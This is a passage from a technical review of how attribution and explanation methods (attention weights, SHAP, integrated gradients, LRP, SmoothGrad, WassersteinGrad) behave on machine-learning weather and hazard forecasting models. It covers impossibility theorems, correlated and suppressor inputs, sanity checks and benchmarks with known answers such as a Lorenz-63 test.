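| Random masks, zero fill | 4 | 3 | 7 | hundreds of runs or more |

### Why attention weights are not attributions

A transformer computes attention weights between regions. For each region, these weights are positive and add up to one. They are easy to map and present as an explanation because the model already computes them.

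A cell's contribution depends on its value as well as its attention weight. If a cell with a value of 0.1 receives 90% of a region's attention and a cell with a value of 8 receives 10%, the first adds 0.09 and the second adds 0.8. The weights are never negative, so they can't show that dry air is suppressing a storm. The network also calculates them before anyone chooses which output to explain, so they are the same for rain and wind. After a few layers, each region's data includes information from many others, so the weight on a region no longer refers only to what was observed there.

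The two-cell model can be written as a weight times a value, f = (B + 0.5) × A, where the weight on A is 3.5. B has no weight of its own because it is part of A's weight, yet setting B to zero would lower the forecast from 7 to 1.

Attention can show which inputs could not have affected a forecast. GraphDOP's transformer lets each point exchange information only with points inside a limited window, so observations beyond its combined reach have a gradient of exactly zero. Laloyaux and colleagues used gradients, not attention weights, to trace a 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, a remote island in the Southern Ocean, back to readings from one satellite channel. Readings over a wide band of latitudes could affect the forecast, but it was most sensitive to those from the west, where the prevailing wind comes from.

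### From millions of scores to one picture

A full attribution for GraphCast gives each grid point 454 scores, one for every combination of variable, height and input time. A forecaster's map can show only one colour per point, so someone has to decide how to reduce the 454 scores to one, and the map depends heavily on that decision.

If moisture near the ground scores +5 at one place and moisture higher up scores −5, they sum to zero, the same as for a place that had no influence. Adding the absolute values gives 10, the same as for a place where both layers strengthened the storm. Taking only the largest score favours one strong influence over many small ones that add up to more.

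Cyclone Xynthia shows how much the signs can matter. Baño-Medina and colleagues describe a narrow filament of moist air where more moisture would have strengthened the winds, with bands on either side where it would have weakened them. The cyclone was therefore sensitive to the contrast between moist and dry air. A map of absolute values would merge the three bands into one broad stripe, suggesting that more moisture anywhere in the area would have strengthened the storm. Averaging the signed values over large blocks could erase the pattern.

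Adding up the time steps removes evidence of movement. The two-cell model combined rain over the town now with earlier rain next door, but a single map would show 4 over the town and 3 next door, as though the model had responded to current rain in both places. A forecaster judging whether the model has recognised an approaching rain band needs to know which rain came first. Adding up the heights also hides whether a storm forecast depends on moist air near the ground or on cold air above it, which a meteorologist would interpret very differently.

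Software sometimes makes these choices for the user. Koprolin and colleagues keep the pressure levels separate for gradients and integrated gradients, but their random masks hide a whole column of air at once, so they produce one map per variable. Aurora takes two input times, but the software exports scores only for the later one because those maps seemed easier to interpret. The integrated-gradients scores add up to the forecast difference only when both times are included, so the exported scores generally don't add up to it.

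The result can also depend on whether the user groups inputs before or after calculating attributions. Suppose a storm forecast equals heat × moisture × wind shear, where each input is 1 and has a baseline of zero. Shapley values give each input a third of the forecast, so heat and moisture together get two thirds. If the user merges heat and moisture into a single input before the calculation, that input gets only half, and wind shear gets the other half.

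Higgs and colleagues recommend grouping scores by physically meaningful features, such as a weather front, and keeping the full set of scores for closer inspection. A map of the scores can still mislead, because many programs scale the colours so that the highest score on each map is always the brightest. A storm with a 3% chance of a tornado can then produce as bright a patch as a storm with a 90% chance.

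## Mathematical limits on what attributions can show

A forecaster using integrated gradients, SHAP or any of a large group of related methods cannot safely assume that a high score for moisture means moister air would raise the forecast further, or that an input with a score of zero makes no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022).

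### One score, opposite models

The proof covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's forecast and the baseline forecast. Linearity concerns models that add up a separate function of each input, and it means that each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Together, these properties make the score equal to the function's value at the actual input minus its value at the baseline, so the function's behavior elsewhere cannot affect the score.

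Suppose the air holds 10 grams of moisture per kilogram and the baseline is perfectly dry air. The table shows three ways a model might turn moisture into points on a storm index.

| Effect of moisture on the index | Score for moisture at 10 grams | Effect of one more gram |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 per gram throughout | 5 | +0.5 |
| Adds 1 per gram up to 5 grams, then nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Adds 1 per gram up to 7.5 grams, then subtracts 1 per gram | 5 | −1 |

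Anyone who sees only the score of 5 can't tell which way the forecast would move. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any score and any behaviour near the actual input, some model has both.

These limits hold under two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must include functions that behave in any given way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately sized neural networks can represent such functions, so the assumptions exclude little beyond very simple models.

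The theorem limits every possible rule for reading the scores. Take a rule that looks at moisture's score and answers "rising" or "falling". Let p be its lowest chance of being right about any rising model, and q its lowest chance of being right about any falling one. Then

p + q ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The same limit applies to testing whether the output responds to an input at all. A developer who suspects that a storm model reacts to a radar artefact can't tell from SHAP scores alone whether it does.

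This is a worst-case result, and training might tend to produce models that avoid the worst case. But Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that for one family of very simple curves, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the curve in at least a quarter of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets, which resemble weather maps more closely.

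The theorem does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient is not complete. For the three models in the table, the gradient is 0.5, 0 and −1, which correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that even this reveals little about a complex model. An explanation is informative in the paper's sense if it narrows the functions the model could be to a measurably simpler set. A gradient at one point is not informative for differentiable functions in general, because a function with a given slope at that point can take almost any value a short distance away. SHAP scores are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both kinds of explanation become informative if the developer can also vouch that the model is simple, for example that its slopes and curvature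 are small or its trees are shallow. Alternatively, the developer can supply an explanation that holds throughout a region around the input.

### Testing the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether a forecast responds to moisture, a user can change moisture by random amounts within a chosen range and check whether the forecast moves. A model that ignores moisture will never produce a false alarm in this test. The test can miss a real response, but the worst-case chance of finding one after n runs is

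1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is the largest change in the input, ε is the size of response that the user wants to detect, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. For a 5% change in the input, a 1% response and a slope of at most 1, each run has a 40% chance of success. Five runs then find the response with a probability of 92%.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can vary separately. With ten inputs, a success rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, so nobody could test all 409,600 numbers in Erickson and colleagues' tornado model this way. But a user can treat a whole pattern as one input, such as 5% more moisture everywhere in the air flowing into a storm. That takes only a handful of runs, and GraphCast finishes each in less than a minute. The answer holds only for that pattern, that size of change and that forecast.

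### Neighbouring pixels and successive hours

Because neighbouring pixels and successive hours contain nearly the same information, a network can often use one in place of another. Suppose that two rain cells, A and B, always hold equal amounts in the training data. Every network of the form

f = wA + (1 − w)B

then makes the same forecast, whatever the value of w. The data can't determine w, so it depends on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts. With 2 millimetres of rain in each cell and a dry baseline, the forecast is 2 and the scores are 2w for A and 2(1 − w) for B. If w is 1, A gets all the credit, and if w is 0, B does. If w is 3, A scores 6 and B scores −4, as though rain in B were holding the forecast down. Each pair of scores accurately describes its own network, but the differences between the pairs have nothing to do with the weather.

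*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a related result, that no ranking of correlated inputs by overall importance can at once match the model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. When inputs A and B are correlated, one network can rely more on A while another, equally accurate, relies more on B. A ranking that matches each network and has no ties must put A first for one and B first for the other, so retraining can change it. If the two inputs are interchangeable, each order is equally likely. Averaging the importance scores over 25 or more retrained models makes the ranking almost stable, but interchangeable inputs then come out tied.

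The effect can be large in boosted decision trees, the type of model behind ProbSevere. When two inputs are correlated, whichever one the first tree happens to use leaves less for the other to explain. In Caraker and colleagues' idealised version of boosting, the importance of the input used first is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, it is more than five times as large, even though the two inputs are equally useful.

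Adding up the scores of interchangeable inputs removes the ambiguity. In the two-cell example, A and B together get 2 for every value of w. A forecaster can therefore trust the total for a rain band more than the pattern within it, provided that the band includes all the interchangeable inputs. Drawing the band's edge takes judgement, and the choice can matter a great deal. In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues describe a fog-forecasting network whose explanations at different scales could give opposite accounts of the model's behaviour. Dropping correlated inputs before training works for a short list of predictors, but on a map it would destroy the spatial patterns that the network needs.

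### Weather that never occurs

Occlusion also depends on w, because setting A to zero while B stays at 2 tests the network on a combination that never appeared in training. The networks agree on all real weather, but for this input they forecast 2(1 − w) millimetres, which is 0 if w is 1, 2 if w is 0, and an impossible −4 if w is 3.

More realistic replacement values help only partly, because wind, pressure and temperature constrain one another. Pasting average temperatures into a cold front introduces only ordinary values, but the front no longer fits the winds around it. Higgs and colleagues point out that common forms of SHAP and integrated gradients create such physically inconsistent inputs by construction. SHAP combines values from different weather situations, and integrated gradients computes gradients at blends of two maps. An equal blend of a map with a cyclone over Ireland and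 a map with one over Denmark contains two half-strength cyclones. Higgs and colleagues add that nobody has yet established how much this distorts attribution scores for realistic weather models.

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible weather by filling in missing inputs with values that fit the others, but it can credit inputs that the network doesn't use. The network with w = 1 uses only A. If average rain is 1 millimetre in each cell, its forecast of 2 is 1 above average. When only B is available, conditional SHAP fills in A as 2, which produces the full forecast. Averaged over both orders, A and B each score 0.5. Ordinary SHAP gives A 1 and B 0, which is correct for this network, but calculating those scores requires running the network on mismatched cells. The user must choose between crediting only the inputs that the network uses and testing it only on weather that could occur.

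### Noisy gradients and moving patches

Gradients need no replacement values, but raw gradient maps tend to be speckled. Many networks consist of a very large number of pieces on which the output changes linearly, and the gradient jumps wherever the input crosses from one piece to the next. The usual remedy is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to N copies of the input and averages their gradients:

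score = (1/N) Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ),

where εᵢ is the noise in copy i. This works well if the noise only makes each pixel's score fluctuate around a fixed value. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, found that in a weather model it also moves the highlighted region across the map.

One reason is pooling, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps only the largest value in each small window. If a window contains 5.0 and 4.9, the whole gradient goes to the location of the 5.0. A little noise can make the other value larger, and the gradient then jumps to that location, although the output has hardly changed. In a deep layer, neighbouring locations can be many kilometres apart on the map. Transformers have a similar weakness, since a small change in the input can redirect attention to other regions. Standard attention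 layers also have no overall limit on how steeply their output can change with the input, so the guarantee for direct testing may not apply to them.

Averaging displaced maps blurs them. Suppose that half of the noisy copies highlight a spot at kilometre 0 and the other half a spot at kilometre 20. SmoothGrad then shows two patches at half strength, while WassersteinGrad shows one patch at full strength at kilometre 10. It treats each map as a pile of sand and looks for the pile that takes the least work to reshape into all the others. The software takes the absolute values of each gradient map and scales them to add up to 1. It then finds the map μ that minimises

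Σ W²(μ, μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the map from copy i, and W² is the smallest possible total of sand moved times the square of the distance. An approximation keeps the running time to about twice that of SmoothGrad. Taking absolute values discards the signs, so a second version multiplies the result by the original gradient to restore them.

A patch at kilometre 10 is a sensible summary if the noise has shifted a single feature back and forth. But if the network responds to two storm cells 20 kilometres apart, the patch will fall between them, at a location that none of the gradients highlighted.

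Essafouri and colleagues tested the method on a network that uses Météo-France data to forecast French weather one hour ahead on a grid of about 2.5 kilometres. They traced rain over Paris back to winds near jet-stream height. Noise that increased the forecast error by less than 1% moved the centre of the highlighted region by 10 to 15 kilometres on average. When the network ran for five steps, using each forecast as input for the next, the shift reached about 115 kilometres. Five shifts of 15 kilometres in the same direction would total only 75, so the later steps seem to magnify the displacement. That 115-kilometre shift is almost the full width of the area that Erickson and colleagues' tornado model covers.

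In 100 cases of heavy rain, WassersteinGrad's maps were much steadier than SmoothGrad's under small disturbances. For one-hour forecasts, a measure of how much the pattern changes was about 21 times lower. The evidence that the maps are also more faithful is weak. On a test that removes highlighted areas and checks the effect on the forecast, the two methods scored 0.762 and 0.757 after five steps, with standard errors of about 0.016.

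A steady explanation is not always desirable for weather forecasts. Higgs and colleagues note that near a tipping point a small change in the atmosphere can have a large effect, so an explanation that changes sharply there may be realistic. The noise in both methods is independent from pixel to pixel, unlike real variations in the weather, and Essafouri and colleagues suggest replacing it with physically realistic disturbances.

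### Useful predictors and physical causes

An input that is unrelated to the hazard can still improve a model's forecast, and a faithful attribution will then give that input a score. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Suppose a satellite reading equals a storm's signal minus the amount of haze, a second instrument measures the haze, and haze has no connection with storms. The best forecast adds the two readings, which cancels the haze. If the signal is 3 and the haze is 1, the satellite reads 2. With a baseline of zero, the satellite reading gets a score of 2 and the haze reading gets a score of 1. A forecaster who sees these scores could easily conclude that haze is a sign of storms.

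This arithmetic follows an example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, by Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024). They list gradients, integrated gradients, LRP and SHAP among the methods that credit suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that looking only at the top-ranked inputs doesn't generally avoid this problem. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, a useful reading and a useless one share some noise, and the best linear model uses the useless one to cancel it. The weight on the useless reading, relative to the useful one, is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between their noise, and s₁ and s₂ are the noise levels in the useful and useless readings. If c is 0.8 and the useful reading is twice as noisy as the useless one, the useless reading gets 1.6 times as much weight, with the opposite sign.

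Such scores could be defended as correct, since the forecast would get worse without the haze reading, but Haufe and colleagues question whether it makes sense to speak of a model "using" an input in such cases. If the real haze thickened, the haze reading would rise, the satellite reading would fall by the same amount, and the forecast would stay the same. The forecast changes only if someone edits the haze reading alone, which again creates a combination that could not occur.

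Many good predictors are effects of the hazard rather than causes. Rotating winds in a storm wrap the rain into a hook shape, which appears on radar as a hook echo. Erasing the hook from the radar image might lower the tornado probability a network predicts, but it would not weaken the storm.

To test whether a pattern causes an event, researchers have to change the weather or a physical simulation of it. Hui and colleagues used a simulation to study El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. They trained networks on output from a simplified physical model of the ocean and atmosphere, then used an explanation method to find the patterns behind the networks' forecasts of extreme events. Nudging the physical model along those patterns from near-neutral conditions generally produced a strong El Niño, or its cold counterpart La Niña, ten months later. Nudging it in the opposite direction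 could prevent one. The patterns therefore had a causal effect within the simulation, but the real ocean might not respond in the same way, because the south-eastern Pacific part of the patterns may be peculiar to that model.

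## Tests in which the correct explanation is known

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real storm forecast, so researchers test attribution methods on artificial problems. They choose the rule that links inputs to outputs, train a network on examples of it, and compare each method's scores with the rule. In a simpler check that needs no such rule, researchers damage a network and see whether its explanations change.

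### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned numbers in trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This erases what the network learned, so a method that explains that learning should then produce a different map. In another check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

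Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation failed. It is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture and uses no network or training data. A neatly outlined hook echo might well convince a forecaster, even if the network had learned nothing about tornadoes.

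The result for integrated gradients and input times gradient depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. After they randomized several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute value of their scores was still similar. But when they included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the network does. On a radar map with rain in one corner and zeros elsewhere, input times gradient cannot highlight anything outside that corner.

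A method can pass these checks by responding to the network and still misdescribe it. Failing them may not prove that a method is faulty. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. When pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. When a picture contains a single object, a good explanation and an edge detector will highlight much the same pixels, so the check can't easily tell them apart.

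### A climate with a known formula

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature. Each had 458 grid points, and the correlations between places came from real observations. They gave every grid point its own function, a line with five bends that passes through zero, and added up the results to get an imaginary regional climate index:

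y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).

Here xᵢ is the difference from the average temperature at place i. Each place contributes separately, so with average temperatures as the baseline, the correct attribution for place i is Cᵢ(xᵢ).

They trained a fully connected network, in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next, on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, it accounted for slightly more than 99% of the variation in the index (an R² slightly above 0.99). They then compared the attribution maps with the formula. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) each had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the correct answer. The average was almost zero for the gradient and for SmoothGrad.

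The gradient did badly because the correct answers were contributions, which it does not measure. If the index rises by 1.5 for each degree of warming at some place, that place contributes +3 when it is two degrees warmer than usual and −3 when it is two degrees colder, but its gradient is 1.5 in both cases.

The 0.8 is more puzzling because setting one place to zero changes the formula's total by exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ), so occlusion would score 1 if the network had learned the formula exactly. The shortfall must therefore come from the network. As with the interchangeable rain cells, a network can rely on one place for part of a neighbour's contribution and still predict the index almost perfectly. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that the network only approximates the formula. They also explained a linear regression that accounted for only 65% of the variation, and those explanations had an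 average correlation of about 0.55 with the correct answer. The benchmark score therefore depends on both the explanation method and how closely the network matches the formula.

The formula also leaves out interactions between places. Occlusion and input times gradient count interactions twice, as they did with the rain in the two-cell model, so this test does not reveal their main weakness.

### Losing the sign of a contribution

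The benchmark exposed a serious fault in LRP's alpha-1-beta-0 rule, which keeps only positive contributions within the network. In one test case the Atlantic lowered the index, but the rule's map showed the whole ocean raising it. The rule divides relevance into positive shares at every layer, so each input gets the same sign as the final prediction.

The rule highlighted important places whether they supported the prediction or counted against it. Its maps matched the sizes of the true contributions, ignoring sign, better than they matched the positive contributions alone. This mixing disappeared when Mamalakis and colleagues explained a linear model instead, so it may get worse as networks become more complex.

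Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, repeated the exercise with a convolutional network. Each image was 65 pixels square and contained circular and square frames of random size and position. The network decided which shape covered more pixels, and it was right on just over 99% of 50,000 test images. In one image, the squares covered 270 pixels and the circle 180. Compared with a blank image, the squares' pixels should therefore count towards the answer "squares" and the circle's pixels against it.

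The table shows approximate correlations with the correct answer. The sea-temperature figures are averages over 100,000 cases, except for the alpha-1-beta-0 figure, which comes from one example and ignores signs. The frame figures come from a few worked examples.

| Method | Sea-temperature test | Frames test |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
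| Occlusion | 0.8 | not tested |
| Deep SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values | not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, alpha-1-beta-0 | 0.58 | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP, composite | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |
| PatternAttribution | not tested | 0.4 |

The alpha-1-beta-0 rule again gave both shapes scores of the same sign. PatternAttribution, which is designed to separate the informative part of an image from the rest, also gave positive scores to the losing shape. The composite version of LRP did best. It uses the basic rule in the last, fully connected layers to preserve the signs, and alpha-1-beta-0 in the convolutional layers to reduce the speckle that lowered the scores of the gradient-based methods.

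In a further experiment, Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer so that its predictions stayed the same. The frames were now 0 and the background −1. Input times gradient and most LRP rules then gave the frames no credit, because anything multiplied by zero is zero, and highlighted their outlines instead. Integrated gradients did the same when its baseline stayed at zero, though moving the baseline to −1 would restore the original scores. A change of units could have the same effect in a weather model. Switching to Celsius, for example, could leave air at exactly 0 °C with no credit.

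The frames test has its own weakness, because its answer key describes the task and not the network. A network might distinguish the shapes mainly by their corners and curves. A faithful map would then highlight the corners and score lower for leaving out the straight sides.

### Ranking methods without an answer key

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, make a similar objection to benchmarks in general. They argue that a "correct" explanation of a trained network is only an approximation, because nobody knows exactly which information the network uses. They therefore scored explanation methods on five properties that don't require a known correct explanation.

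Their networks received a global map of one year's temperatures from a climate model simulation of 1920 to 2080 and had to identify the decade. For each property, they scaled a method's score so that 0 means no better than a random map and 1 means perfect. The results below are for a fully connected network, except the last row, which also covers a convolutional network.

| Property | How they measured it | Scores |
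|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Add slight noise to the input and see whether the explanation stays similar | 0.85–0.93 for all methods |
| Faithfulness | Replace the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the predicted decade changes | Up to 0.6, with input times gradient, integrated gradients and basic LRP at the top |
| Randomisation | Scramble the network's numbers and see whether the explanation changes | 0.58–0.99, with gradient-type sensitivity methods at the top |
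| Complexity | See whether a few pixels hold most of the score | Up to 0.47, with attribution methods slightly ahead |
| Localisation | See whether the highest scores fall in the North Atlantic, where a cold patch is a known sign of climate change | At most 0.33 |

No method ranked first on every property. Attribution methods were more faithful, while sensitivity methods responded more to scrambling. The difference in faithfulness partly reflects how the researchers defined it. They tested it by replacing pixels, which removes each pixel's contribution, and attribution methods try to measure that contribution while gradients don't. On a second measure of faithfulness, the gradient-type methods scored below the random map. Bommer and colleagues advise scientists to decide which properties matter for their problem and choose a method accordingly.

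The low localisation scores are hard to interpret because the methods may have missed the North Atlantic, or the networks may not have relied on it. Bommer and colleagues suspect that they chose the region badly.

Their results also conflict with those of the frames test on composite LRP, which was the most robust method on their convolutional network but less faithful than most other attribution methods. The two studies used different networks, data and scoring. Smooth maps that filled in the whole shape scored well in the frames test, while the removal test favored maps that highlighted the pixels that could change the network's output. Neither result is enough to make composite LRP the standard choice for weather models.

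### Signals planted in time

With time-series data, researchers often plant a signal at a known time and check whether the explanation highlights it. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, criticise an earlier benchmark that raised or lowered one stretch of a series and treated the whole stretch as the correct answer, because a network might need only part of that stretch or might use information outside it.

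Turbé and colleagues designed artificial data in which the network has to combine at least two signals. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) describes a version with slow waves lasting 500 time steps and two faster bursts of 100 steps each, placed at random. The class depends on whether the two bursts' frequencies add up to more than 60, so the network usually can't determine the class from one burst alone.

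They then corrupted the time steps with the highest scores, measured how far the network's confidence fell, and did the same for the steps with the lowest scores. They also corrupted random parts of the training data so that confidence wouldn't fall just because the network had never encountered corrupted data. They tested six methods, including integrated gradients and several versions of SHAP, with three kinds of network. A developer of a radar model could likewise hide random patches and scans during training, which would make later occlusion tests more trustworthy.

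Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, checked whether planted-signal tests and corruption tests rate explanations the same way. Their series had 150 steps of random noise with one added shape, such as a pulse or a wave. The two classes differed in the shape's height or length. They trained two kinds of network on eight such datasets and explained the results with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. They scored each explanation on how well it located the shape and on how much the network's confidence fell when they replaced the steps with the highest attributions.

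The two scores correlated only weakly and often differed on which class had the better explanations. In seven of the eight datasets, the methods located the taller or longer shape more accurately. If storm models behave similarly, explanations could be better for intense storms than for marginal ones, and an average over all storms would hide the difference.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that a network can recognise one class by a tall pulse and the other by the absence of one. Replacing the small pulse would then barely affect the network's confidence, even though that pulse is the planted answer. Baer (2026), who introduces software for generating such data in *xaitimesynth*, adds that a planted shape can change a series' overall statistics and give the network an unintended shortcut. Researchers still use planted signals as the correct answer, as *Towards A Unified Information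 Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) does when comparing a new method with eleven others.

### Deriving the answer from physics

Higgs and colleagues obtained reference explanations from the equations of a physical system, with no planted signal. They used Lorenz-63, a three-variable model of convection that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 and that scientists still use to study chaos:

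dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz,

with σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. Over time, the point (x, y, z) traces a shape like a butterfly, circling within one wing and now and then crossing to the other. Within a wing, small disturbances stay small. Near the crossing, they can decide which wing the system enters next. Like the weather, the system is easier to predict at some times than at others.

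The network received x, y and z and predicted their values 0.25 time units (25 steps of the numerical solution) later. Higgs and colleagues trained it on part of a simulated run of 200,000 steps, and it reached an R² of 0.9999 on a later part they held back.

They built the references by differentiating the equations. For example, dz/dt contains the product xy, so a small increase in y changes the growth rate of z by x times as much. A higher y therefore pushes z up in the wing where x is positive and down in the other wing. They did this for every pair of variables and carried the results through all 25 steps to get a 3×3 table J, whose entry Jᵢⱼ is the change in forecast variable i for a small change in input j. This table is the tangent linear model of the equations, and it is calculated without using the network.

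Since different methods measure different things, Higgs and colleagues made three references from J:

| Reference | Formula | Methods it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Jᵢⱼ | Gradient |
| State-weighted | xⱼ · Jᵢⱼ | Input times gradient, LRP |
| Path-integrated | (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ Jᵢⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα | Integrated gradients, Shapley values |

In the last row, x′ is the baseline, here the system's average state. Each formula is taken from an existing attribution method but uses the derivatives of the equations instead of the network's. The first reference is a standard quantity in meteorology, and Higgs and colleagues devised the other two for this study. LRP and Shapley values correspond less closely to these formulas because they use their own procedures.

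They compared seven methods with the references at 500 points on the butterfly, using nine scores per point. The methods fell into the three groups in the table, and each group agreed best with its own reference. In the two attribution groups, the signs of the scores matched their own group's reference in 90% to 100% of cases and the other group's in 65% to 76%. The sizes of the scores separated the groups more sharply. They had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with their own group's reference, excluding the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, and 0.19 to 0.33 with the other group's.

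Gradients were almost uncorrelated with the methods in the input-times-gradient group (−0.08 to 0.02), although they explained the same forecasts by the same network. A forecaster who saw both maps might conclude that one was wrong, when both could be correct. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule was less similar to the rest of its group, with a correlation of 0.68 with input times gradient, compared with 0.95 for the other two LRP rules.

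### Accurate forecasts with the wrong sensitivities

To find where on the butterfly the explanations departed from physics, Higgs and colleagues then measured how far the pattern of scores differed from the reference at each point. They also measured how unevenly the system stretches small disturbances, by dividing the stretch in the most affected direction by the stretch in the least affected one. This ratio tends to be high near the crossing.

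For six of the seven methods, the explanations were closer to the matching reference where the ratio was higher, with rank correlations between explanation error and ratio of −0.46 to −0.80. Forecast errors, however, tended to grow with the ratio, with a correlation of 0.23. The explanations therefore agreed with physics least inside the wings, where the forecasts were best.

Higgs and colleagues' explanation is that errors grow slowly inside a wing, so a network can have many incorrect sensitivities there and still forecast well. Training corrects wrong forecasts, but nothing in it directly corrects wrong slopes. Suppose the true rule is f = x and a network has learned

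f = x + 0.01 · sin(100x).

The model's forecasts are never wrong by more than 0.01, an error that few tests would detect. But its slope varies between 0 and 2, while the true slope is always 1. Someone who computed the gradient at a point where the slope is 0 would conclude that the input had no effect.

A correlation of 0.23 is weak, so many points with accurate forecasts also had good explanations. Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers measured agreement. Where the stretching is mostly in one direction, a network only has to get that direction right to score well. Inside the wings, the true sensitivities are more even, so small mistakes lower the score more. Higgs and colleagues attribute the agreement to this geometry, not to forecast skill. The study is therefore strong evidence that an accurate network can have unphysical sensitivities, but weaker evidence that explanations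 get worse as forecasts get better.

### Is the explanation wrong, or the model?

Backpropagation computes the network's gradient exactly, so if the gradient differs from J, the network responds to its inputs differently from the real system, and the explanation still describes the network correctly. One can check this by raising y slightly and running both the network and the equations again. If the change in the network's forecast matches the gradient and the change in the equations' forecast doesn't, the error is in the network.

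Such a report helps a developer find a flaw that the usual accuracy scores would not have revealed, but it can still mislead a forecaster who reads it as a map of the real storm.

Much of the error in the alpha-1-beta-0 explanations comes from the method. The other LRP rules gave results close to input times gradient on the same network, so the network can't account for the difference.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are harder to judge because both can run the network on states that never occur. Even the baseline may be such a state, since the average of a butterfly-shaped set can lie outside the set. The equations still hold for these states, but the network wasn't trained on them and its output could be almost anything. A disagreement with the reference might therefore reflect behaviour that has no bearing on the network's real forecasts. Choosing a baseline from states that do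 occur reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### From three variables to the atmosphere

Higgs and colleagues call Lorenz-63 a best case. Its equations are known exactly, and a long simulation can cover nearly every state it visits. GraphCast takes in about 471 million numbers, and a few decades of weather cover only a tiny part of what the atmosphere could do. A network trained under those conditions has far more ways to be accurate for the wrong reasons. This suggests the gap could be wider in full-scale models, but Higgs and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether it appears in operational ones.

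Adjoints of physics-based weather models could serve as references for a network's gradients, but those models are also approximations, so when the two sets of sensitivities differ, either could be wrong. In Lorenz-63, the equations define the system exactly, so the sensitivities derived from them are the correct ones.

The artificial tests also leave out much of what makes weather models hard to explain. The sea-temperature formula has no interactions, and the frames have no time axis. The Lorenz network makes one forecast directly from the true state, so explaining it doesn't require tracing back through a chain of its own predictions. It also has only three inputs, so there is no need to summarize millions of scores in one picture.

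A method that works on a small problem can fail on a larger one. In the frames test, the gradient-based methods produced speckled but recognisable maps. Mamalakis and colleagues then applied the same methods to a network almost twice as deep, which counted atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) in climate simulations. The resulting maps were too noisy to support firm conclusions about what the network was doing.

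Failures in artificial tests carry over to real forecasts more reliably when they come from a method's arithmetic. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule will pass the sign of the prediction back to the inputs in a storm model, as it did in the artificial climate, and input times gradient will give an input of zero no attribution in any network. But a correlation of 0.8 on artificial sea temperatures is a poor guide to the score the same method would get on a hurricane forecast. Higgs and colleagues propose filling the gap between artificial tests and real forecasts with models of intermediate complexity, which have known dynamics but resemble the atmosphere more closely than three equations do.

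## Explanations of working weather and hazard models

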